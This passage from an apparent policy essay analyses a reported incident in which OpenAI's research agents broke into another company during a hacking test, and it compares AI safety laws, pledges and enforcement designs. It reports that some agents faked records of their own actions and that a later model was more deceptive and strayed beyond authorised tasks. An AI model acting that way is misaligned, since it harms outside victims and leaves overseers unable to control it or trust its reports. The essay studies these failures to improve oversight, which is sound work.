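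Even so, the gain from continuing seems small. Suppose a pause would have cost OpenAI $2 million and it expected a break-in at another company to cost it $500 million. It would have gained by continuing only if it put the chance of a break-in below 1 in 250. After the takeover in early July, anyone who had seriously considered the risk would have struggled to defend such a low estimate, which suggests that staff did not weigh the danger at all. But if staff expected a break-in to cost OpenAI only $10 million, because the victim would bear most of the harm and fines would be low, the company would have gained by continuing at any chance below 20 percent, and the restart could have been a calculated risk.

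Calculation is more plausible for earlier decisions about money and staff. OpenAI already had software that read its coding agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but the company had concentrated on those agents rather than on research runs. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If executives rejected that monitoring because it would be expensive or slow research, they accepted a risk in return for a gain, even if the staff on call in June knew nothing about it. If nobody thought research runs needed it, normalization or an oversight is more likely. OpenAI has not said which happened.

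### What the evidence favours

The table applies the signs from the opening section to what is public so far. The last column lists records that a court or a reviewer with compulsory access could demand.

| Sign | Public evidence | Favours | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the anomaly | Staff investigated the June alert and opened a security incident in July | Normalization | The original entries, with any later changes |
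| The rule | California alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies | Calculation, if staff knew | The rules for stopping a test in force on 27 June |
| Information for reviewers | METR and Redwood received unredacted transcripts; California says OpenAI withheld incident details | Neither clearly | The subpoenas, OpenAI's answers and its reasons for each omission |
| Reasons written at the time | None has become public | Neither | Messages about the June run and the July restart; rejected requests for monitoring |
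| Timing | Warnings grew more serious over several weeks | Normalization, weakly | A history of changes to the testing rules, with the reasons |
| Conduct after the harm | OpenAI published a detailed account and admitted missing early signals, but disputes the suit | Normalization, weakly | Drafts of the account and the evidence behind it |

Given this evidence, normalization or ordinary incompetence is a more likely explanation than calculation for how staff handled the alerts. There is much less evidence about the executives who decided how much to spend on isolation and monitoring. Most of the evidence for normalization also comes from OpenAI, which wrote its report with lawyers involved and had reason to expect lawsuits.

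OpenAI's alleged refusal to answer California is hard to interpret. The company seems to have shared more with reviewers it invited than with a state that could punish it. A company hiding guilt would do that, but so might one whose lawyers feared that honest records would help its opponents. The refusal would be much stronger evidence of calculation if it concerned incidents before July that staff had plainly recognised as serious.

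The lawsuit may never establish why OpenAI went ahead. California's unfair competition law does not generally require proof of intent, so the state could win without showing OpenAI's reasons. The parties could also settle before the most useful documents become public.

### What each remedy has changed

The review revealed how the agents organised themselves, what goals they pursued and how many took part. California's investigation counted more than 80 incidents and made OpenAI's alleged resistance public. Neither has yet explained the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, but only the lawsuit gives anyone the power to demand the records.

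OpenAI made its most drastic change before either remedy could have taken effect. It stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, four days before METR and Redwood agreed the terms of their investigation. By the time California sued, OpenAI had also announced tighter isolation, wider monitoring and clearer rules about who could stop a test. The review helped OpenAI analyse the agents' behaviour but did not cover OpenAI's repairs. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged the repairs, since outside lawyers took part in the response, but so may the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

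Under one of its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause work if monitoring raises a severe alert and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. This would have mattered on 27 June, when staff had to justify stopping rather than continuing. Allinson thought NASA's managers should likewise have had to justify launching Challenger. The rule helps against normalization because it does not depend on staff feeling alarmed. It would do less against executives willing to overrule staff or limit what the monitors cover, and the monitoring gaps that METR reported in October suggest that coverage needs outside checks.

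Both explanations could also account for OpenAI's next major decision. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

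Under the normalization explanation, the break-in shocked staff into taking such behaviour seriously again, and they refused to treat another bad result as routine. Under the calculation explanation, the leaders' priorities had not changed, but the expected cost of a release had risen. By September the company was under investigation, and a second failure would have been much harder to excuse. If an early release was worth $200 million and a failure would lose $1 billion, raising the chance of failure from 10 to 30 percent would have changed the decision. OpenAI may also have thought that customers would not want a model that deceived them.

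The decision counts against a crude version of California's argument, in which OpenAI always puts speed first. It is weaker evidence of what the company would have done before July. Minutes of the decision could show whether people discussed the test results, the investigation or both. The November release of GPT-6.2 Astra offers another check. If OpenAI held Astra to the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed, the standard was a real constraint. If OpenAI loosened the standard for Astra, an investigator would need to know who approved the change and why.

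## What current AI laws, pledges and bills assume

OpenAI decided for itself in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough to release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none lets an official make that decision for a developer, and the largest fine for a single violation is $3 million. The three states rely mainly on developers to write their own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. The European Union can order a model off the market and impose far larger fines, but its inquiries into AI developers are at an early stage, so nobody knows yet how firmly it will use those powers.

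### Five questions to ask of a law

Legislators who expect developers to hide dangers will want reviewers with compulsory access, and penalties that leave developers worse off for lying than for telling the truth. Legislators who expect staff to stop noticing dangers will want outsiders who can follow a problem over several releases, and a duty to report events that staff may think harmless. The table shows what the main laws provide, and what six companies agreed to in the accord they signed at the White House.

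| Instrument | Who reviews | With what access | What the developer must report | Maximum cost of a violation | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer, which must describe how it uses outsiders | Outsiders have no right of access | Its safety framework; a report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million | No official |
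| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, as in California | Outsiders have no right of access | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No official |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with audits from January 2028 | An auditor that the developer chooses and pays, every year | All materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | Much the same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No official |
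| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission, with independent experts | Technical access to the model, on the Commission's demand | Serious incidents; documents and information on request | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board | Whatever the company allows | Nothing that the law can enforce | No legal penalty | The company |

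The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar because Illinois borrowed heavily from the other two, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

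### Who reviews, and what they may see

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require it to commission an audit. With each new model, the company must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part, so readers can see when a developer used none, which they often could not before. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* imposes the same duties.

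Illinois went further and became the first state to require an annual outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have staff or contractors with expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

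These rules would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. Gujarat at least stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, whereas the Illinois audit rules set no such limit.

The auditor's access is broader than most evaluators have had, because it includes unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to work on its premises. Security is a good reason for these limits, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it hard to compare this year's evidence with last year's.

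The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and officials who ask for the report get a redacted version. The developer decides on the redactions before it has to justify them, so the full warning may go only to the company that already knows about the danger.

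Europe relies on a public reviewer, the European Commission, which can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and appoint independent experts to help, under detailed rules it adopted this year. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover the technical means by which companies must give access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft rules would have let officials demand source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to the law firm CMS.

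The Commission can evaluate a model without being invited, and the developer does not choose the experts. That is much closer to what a reviewer needs when a company is hiding something. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so a developer may go years without an evaluation. Routine outside testing comes instead from the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a company could often use the second exception honestly.

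### What developers have to report

The state laws require developers to report any "critical safety incident", but few events would qualify. In California, theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk.

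An amendment narrowed the California bill by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature and a California State Assembly page. This excludes many near misses, the events from which aviation learned most. Under a similar rule, the airline crew that narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles in 1974 would not have had to report it.

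The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on interpretation. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the publicly known damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category that might apply is deception. Some agents faked part of the record of their own actions. OpenAI could argue that this happened in a hacking test and did not increase the risk of a catastrophe. California could reply that the test was designed to measure attacks on practice targets, not to make agents deceive OpenAI. Both interpretations are plausible, and the company is the first to choose between them.

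OpenAI announced the break-in the day after it realised that its agents were probably responsible, so a reporting deadline would have made little difference by then. A report in late June would have been far more useful, but the staff who investigated that month's alert did not think the test needed to stop. California's 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers a critical incident, so it does not begin if staff explain the event away.

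New York and Illinois start the reporting deadline differently, giving a developer 72 hours from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical incident has occurred. The state could therefore argue that the deadline started when staff had the facts, even if they drew the wrong conclusion from them. This is one of the few provisions in the three laws that would counter normalization of deviance, but it applies only to the small number of events that meet the definition of a critical incident.

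Another useful provision makes it easier to notice when a developer loosens its standards. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so anyone can compare the old limit with the new one, as with the anomaly register described earlier. However, the developer does not need anyone's approval, and it can release a model under the looser rule before publishing the change. It can also wait until release to publish its report on a new model, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

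Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, usually every three months. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, but in New York the state office must agree to the change.

California and Illinois protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. This protection would help an engineer like Bob Ebeling, whose warning about the O-rings concerned a danger his company's procedures allowed. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send the reporting employee monthly updates and share the reports with their directors every quarter. The protection covers only staff whose work is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, and the Legislature removed contractors from California's bill. New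 York's act has no whistleblower section.

### When the law enforces a company's own rules

In all three states, a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute that shows how hard this rule may be to enforce. She presents the findings of The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety promises and is a party to the dispute.

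In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics said that under the company's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

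OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. This has some logic, because a model that soon loses track of its task has less chance to do damage. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Under its interpretation, the safeguards depended on a finding the company could not reliably make, so a dangerous model might never trigger them. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear and OpenAI had broken its promise.

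Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release. California's attorney general could have sued afterwards, for a penalty of up to $1 million for a single violation. OpenAI could then have defended itself by explaining what its own authors had meant by the rule. A court would have had less reason to listen to that explanation if the state had written the rule.

The dispute fits both explanations for a dangerous release. Executives who wanted to ship the product could have searched the text for a loophole, or staff who considered the model safe could have sincerely read the rule to match their belief. An auditor with access to the discussions might have been able to tell which happened, but the law in force in February did not provide for an auditor.

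Other companies' frameworks have proved just as flexible. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. According to Gallagher, Google first told her organisation that the older model's evaluations still applied. It later said that it had done more, but did not give the organisation published results. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not cover a coding model.

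A legal penalty for breaking a promise also gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this document is much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

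Anthropic may have had an innocent reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal document. If missing an ambitious target could lead to a fine, lawyers would press the company to remove the target. Separate documents let the voluntary policy stay ambitious, but the state can then enforce only the weaker legal one. An audit would not help much, because a developer can easily pass an audit against weak rules. The Illinois law has the same problem, because its auditors will check developers against frameworks that the developers wrote.

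Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company gave in. People under that pressure could lie about a test result or persuade themselves that it was less serious than it looked. Fines for missing a threshold increase the pressure unless someone outside the company decides whether the model has crossed it.

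### What a violation costs

California and New York both reduced their penalties to the current levels. California's Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, New York's governor first signed an act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state then amended these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

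Even the original amounts would have been small for the largest developers. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue earlier in the year at close to $20 billion annually, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

In the earlier example of a $200 million release, suppose that honest disclosure would cost the developer the whole release, while a developer caught lying would lose the release and pay one of these fines. With a fine of $1 million, lying pays unless the chance of discovery is above 99.5 percent. With a fine of $3 million, that threshold is still above 98 percent. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion that faces the European maximum of $900 million, the threshold falls to about 18 percent.

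A state could seek a larger penalty by counting many violations. If 80 of the incidents alleged in California's suit against OpenAI had each counted as a separate failure to report, the maximum would have been $80 million in California and $238 million in New York or Illinois. Most of those incidents would probably not meet the definition of a critical incident, so the real figure would be far lower.

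The fine for skipping an audit in Illinois is also modest. A moderate audit on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues costs $1 million or more, and the maximum fine for a first failure to have one is $1 million. A developer that cared only about money might skip the audit, at least until the $3 million fines began. But developers would also have to consider their reputations, because refusing the country's first compulsory AI audit would attract attention.

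In all three laws, smaller frontier developers must report critical incidents and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty sections cover only large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue could therefore train a very capable model without facing these fines.

Under these laws, a developer does not break the ban on misleading statements if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible because a fine cannot deter a developer from making a false statement it believes is true. Requiring the statement to be reasonable stops a company from escaping a fine merely because its staff believed something absurd.

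In Europe, the Commission can fine a company that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover. The same maximum applies to a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These are the only penalties in the table large enough to matter to a calculating developer. They also apply to a developer that should have seen a danger but did not.

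Publication can hurt a company more than the fine. Customers may leave after a bad report, and a published promise can support a suit under older law, as in California's case against OpenAI. The state statutes preserve such suits because their duties add to other law rather than replace it. But publication has these effects only if the company publishes something specific enough to prove false.

### Who can stop a release

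The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 unless they have filed a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the state does not assess the model before accepting the statement, which covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has copied the arrangement.

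This is registration, useful mainly because officials will know whom to call. Neither state can refuse a statement on the ground that the model is dangerous. California doesn't require registration, and its attorney general can use SB 53 to recover money but not to block a model's release. The attorney general can still ask a court for an order under other laws, as in the suit against OpenAI, but courts usually act only after something has gone wrong.

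According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that officials may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and that the Commission can then make the developer's promises binding. This resembles the compliance strategy Vaughan favours.

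A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a slow withdrawal order would let the developer keep much of what it earned from the release. Such an order would also have done little about the July break-in, which happened during an internal test.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of the companies were already doing parts of what they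 promised.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted the ones that Stan (2026) lists in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

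The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the companies have to finish the standards. An auditor hired early might help make the standards stricter, but a developer could also adjust the standards to fit what the auditor has already found. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task, and still meet the hiring deadline.

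Six companies will also be looking for auditors at the same time. Latham & Watkins warns that ordinary auditing firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Unlike Illinois, the accord does not ban financial ties, so a company in a hurry could settle for an assessor that depends on it for other work.

The companies might still learn something from the accord. A developer whose staff have stopped noticing a problem could benefit from a capable auditor in early 2027, a year before Illinois requires one. Board members would also have a reason to ask about safety regularly. Both benefits depend on leaders wanting to hear bad news. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. He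 dismisses review too quickly, but he is right that the accord has no consequences for a company that ignores it.

The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will later make its steps law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reports, while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The administration also created a voluntary government review of new models in June. In March, it had asked Congress to override state AI laws, but according to Gallagher it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could remove California's duties without adding any of its own.

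### Bills and lawsuits

On the day the President and the companies reached the accord, agreeing that outsiders should examine frontier models, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory. The timing shows that the disagreement was mainly about whether companies should be free to decline.

State legislators have begun work on rules for who may audit AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures enacted in 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups to develop standards for independent auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study a licensing system of its own. The coalition supports these measures and testified for California's.

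A register could exclude auditors who sell favourable reports, and shared standards would give the others a firmer benchmark than a developer's own framework. But if officials defined an audit too broadly, a university team that wanted to test a public model without permission might have to register first. The West Virginia researchers who exposed Volkswagen were not approved auditors. Even approved auditors will struggle to measure some dangers because, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want.

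Existing state laws do little for victims. New York and Illinois expressly give them no right to sue over a violation, and under California's SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law. Liability bills are meant to address this. A bill that made developers pay for such harm would appeal to anyone who thinks developers' leaders respond mainly to money, but the payment would have to be much larger than the fines legislators have so far been willing to impose.

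Other proposals assume that no combination of reports and fines will be enough. One bill in Congress would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under a ban, the developer would no longer judge whether a particular system is safe, so the rule would apply equally to leaders who took a gamble and staff who had stopped worrying. But inspectors would still have to find out what companies were training, and someone would have to decide when a system had become capable enough to fall under the ban. If the developer made that decision, staff could explain away a rising score as they might explain away a warning.

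The nonprofits that sued several AI companies on 12 November have chosen the courts instead. Like California, they rely on the state's unfair competition law. They want an injunction, a court order that would bind the companies before more harm occurs. The state's AI law does not provide this power to stop developers. The judge would have to decide how dangerous a technology is without a regulator's staff or technical standards, so the nonprofits could lose even if they are right about the risk.

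### The developer that lawmakers had in mind

Most of these laws, pledges and bills don't fit either explanation for a dangerous release very well. They would work best with a developer whose staff recognise a serious danger and whose leaders hear about it, report it and act. The California Legislature came close to admitting this when it wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

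A developer that has come to see a danger as normal can comply honestly with almost everything in the state laws. It can publish a framework, test its models against limits it has gradually relaxed, explain the changes, and report no critical incidents because it does not think there have been any. An Illinois auditor might notice the pattern, but the auditor's main task will be to check whether the company followed its own rules.

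A calculating developer can comply on paper too, by writing a vague framework and interpreting any duty to report as narrowly as possible. The fines are too small to deter it from lying, even if whistleblower protections make discovery much more likely.

The state laws also do not ensure that leaders respond to bad news. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is one newspaper's account, and it does not establish whether the executives thought the warnings were mistaken or merely inconvenient. In either case, a law that only required the warnings to reach them would have achieved nothing. SB 53 requires companies to send employees' concerns to their directors every quarter, but it does not require the directors to act on a danger that the company's safety framework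 permits.

The European law comes closest to covering both explanations for risky releases. Officials can examine a model themselves when its developer sees no problem, and can impose a serious penalty when the developer hides one. The law's practical weakness is that the Commission needs enough skilled staff to know which models to examine and when a company's answers are incomplete. If the Commission mostly waits for developers' own reports, it will depend on their honesty and attention nearly as much as California does.

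### The case for learning first

Supporters of the state laws would say it is too early to demand more. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed test could become useless within a year, but developers would still have to spend time passing it. A wrong rule could even make normalization worse by giving staff a procedure that no longer had much to do with the danger.

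*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that governments risk locking in bad policies if they act too soon and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies know most about their models, the state trusts them to manage the risks, but it makes them disclose their reasons and gives public bodies the means to check. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and one adviser is now at OpenAI, but the argument does not depend on trusting either company.

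California's decision to begin with a less detailed law, SB 53, has much in its favor. Before SB 53, the state could not have fined a developer specifically for breaking its own published safety framework. If California had begun with a detailed law, New York and Illinois might have copied a worse one. Legislators also learned from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that a framework needs clear triggers and someone outside the company to interpret them, which few people could have shown so concretely in 2025.

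Legislators will learn only from what developers report, and the definition of a critical incident leaves out most of the early warnings. If California's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, contains very few, that could mean the models are safe, the law did not require reports of the problems, or companies hid them. Ziosi acknowledges that the state needs more information about serious incidents and better ways to evaluate models. The simplest improvement would be to require confidential reports of near misses, with no penalty for the near miss itself and a large one for hiding it.

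The slow pace is also a problem. Illinois's first audits may not finish until well into 2028, and the state does not have to publish its first summary until January 2029. Companies will have released several generations of models by then. Learning first is reasonable for risks that appear gradually and do limited damage, because legislators can correct their mistakes. It is a much weaker plan for a catastrophe that may come with little warning, and the three laws define their subject as catastrophic risk.

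New York is best placed to act on what it learns because its new office can write regulations and consider extra reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical incident, without new legislation. It could ask every developer to report near misses in 2027 if it judged that this fitted the law's purpose. Only the legislature could raise the fines or let the office hold back a release.

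## Combining review and penalties when the cause is unknown

New York's new office, like any other regulator, will have to respond to risky developers before anyone has established why they take the risks. The internal messages and testimony that could show why usually come out after an accident, if at all. One organisation can also have both problems, as NASA may have. Regulators therefore need remedies that work under either explanation and do not interfere with each other.

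### An invented example

The table gives invented figures for the share of bad releases that each remedy would prevent, first where staff have come to see a danger as normal and then where leaders have calculated that the risk is worth taking.

| Remedy | Normalizing developers | Calculating developers | Average if both kinds are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 60% | 20% | 40% |
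| Penalties alone | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Both, working independently | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| Both, if penalties frighten staff into silence | 37% | 68% | 52.5% |

Let q be the chance that a bad release comes from a normalizing developer. Review alone prevents a share of bad releases equal to 0.2 + 0.4q, and penalties alone prevent 0.6 − 0.5q. The two shares are equal when q is about 0.44, and review is the better remedy above that. Since nobody has a defensible estimate of q, a regulator that could use only one remedy would be guessing which is better.

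Using both remedies makes it less important to guess the cause correctly. If the two work independently, review misses 40 percent of a normalizing developer's bad releases and penalties fail to prevent 90 percent, so together they prevent 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 64 percent. For a calculating developer, they prevent 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 68 percent.

But frightened staff may stop talking to reviewers. If this halves the effect of review on normalizing developers, review and penalties together prevent only 37 percent of their bad releases (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), compared with 60 percent for review alone. Because penalties add so little for these developers, the combination prevents fewer of their bad releases than review alone once review loses more than about 7 percent of its effect.

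Even when penalties silence staff, combining them with review prevents more bad releases overall than review alone unless q is above about 68 percent, because the combination works much better against calculating developers. The risk of silence is therefore a reason to redesign penalties. It justifies dropping them only if the regulator is fairly confident that normalization is the main problem.

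The case for using both remedies is even stronger when one company has both problems. Suppose a bad release is stopped only if staff recognise the danger and leaders decide the risk isn't worth the money. If the remedies affect the two groups separately, review alone stops 12% of these releases (60% × 20%) and penalties alone stop 6%. Together they stop 44%, or 25% if staff stop speaking up.

### Forgiving mistakes in aviation

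Aviation's confidential reporting system, ASRS, reduces this conflict by protecting people who report unintended errors. The rules are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
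- The FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it as proof of the report, which the pilot can show if the FAA later learns of the violation from someone else. The FAA cannot use the report itself as evidence unless it concerns a crime or an accident. A pilot who made a mistake therefore has good reason to report it quickly, but reporting gives no immunity to a pilot who broke the rule on purpose.

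Denmark's experience suggests that such protection matters. In 1997 the country's aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports under a freedom of information law. By 1998 it was receiving half as many as in 1996, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007). In 2001 Parliament made reporting compulsory, banned the authorities from disclosing reports, and barred prosecutions based on them. Two years later, Denmark told ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that reporting had clearly improved.

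The Danish figures measure reports, not safety, and Parliament changed three rules at once, so we cannot tell which one helped most. But the figures make the halving in the invented example look plausible. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) also describes reports dropping dramatically, or even stopping completely, when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who sent them.

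The weakest part of the American rule is its test of intent. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which a pilot lost the protection because his conduct, although not deliberate, was not inadvertent either. Normalization could easily fail the same test, because an engineer who decides that a familiar fault is acceptable has made a choice, even if he sincerely believes the choice is safe. An AI law that copied the rule word for word might deny protection to the people whose reports matter most.

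The five-year condition would also work poorly for a developer. A pilot may go a whole career without a violation, but a company running millions of AI agents could lose its protection within a week. A better rule would withdraw protection when a developer lets the same kind of failure recur without trying to fix it. The FAA has protected companies as well as individuals. In 1990 it began forgoing fines for airlines that disclosed their own violations, as Prentice (1999) explains in *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*.

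### Starting with persuasion

The aviation rule requires officials to judge intent, while responsive regulation has them watch how a company reacts when they point out a problem. Ayres and Braithwaite set out this second approach at length in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite assumes that companies have mixed motives. Executives have "profit-maximising selves and law-abiding selves", and either may prevail at a given time. If regulators rely only on persuasion, companies exploit them when money is at stake. If they rely mostly on punishment, they lose the good will of managers who wanted to comply, and whole industries learn to look for loopholes.

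Braithwaite proposes an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins by trying to persuade the company. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence, and finally revocation. It returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid, because companies know that harsher penalties follow if they don't cooperate. Regulators need the intermediate steps because a threat to close a company over a minor violation isn't credible.

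This helps when the cause is unknown, because a company's reaction is evidence of the cause. Suppose a regulator thinks normalization and calculation are equally likely, and sends the developer a chart showing that a failure rate has tripled. Perhaps 80 percent of normalizing developers would fix the problem, while 30 percent of calculating ones would. If this developer does nothing, the chance that it is calculating rises from 50 to about 78 percent. The chance that it is normalizing falls to about 22 percent, well below the 44 percent threshold, so the regulator has good reason to move on to penalties.

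The evidence that the pyramid works is thin. Braithwaite reports that a study of 96 Australian regulators found that some had enormous powers they hardly ever used, but he says the data could not show how effective those regulators were. His website cites the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which supports mixing persuasion and punishment but gives much less information about the order in which to use them.

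A regulator also has to notice a problem before it can persuade anyone to fix it. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) points to extensive research on how inspectors negotiate on site, but inspectors have little reason to visit a developer that hides a danger or no longer sees it. A calculating developer can also exploit the early steps by promising repairs while it continues to sell the model.

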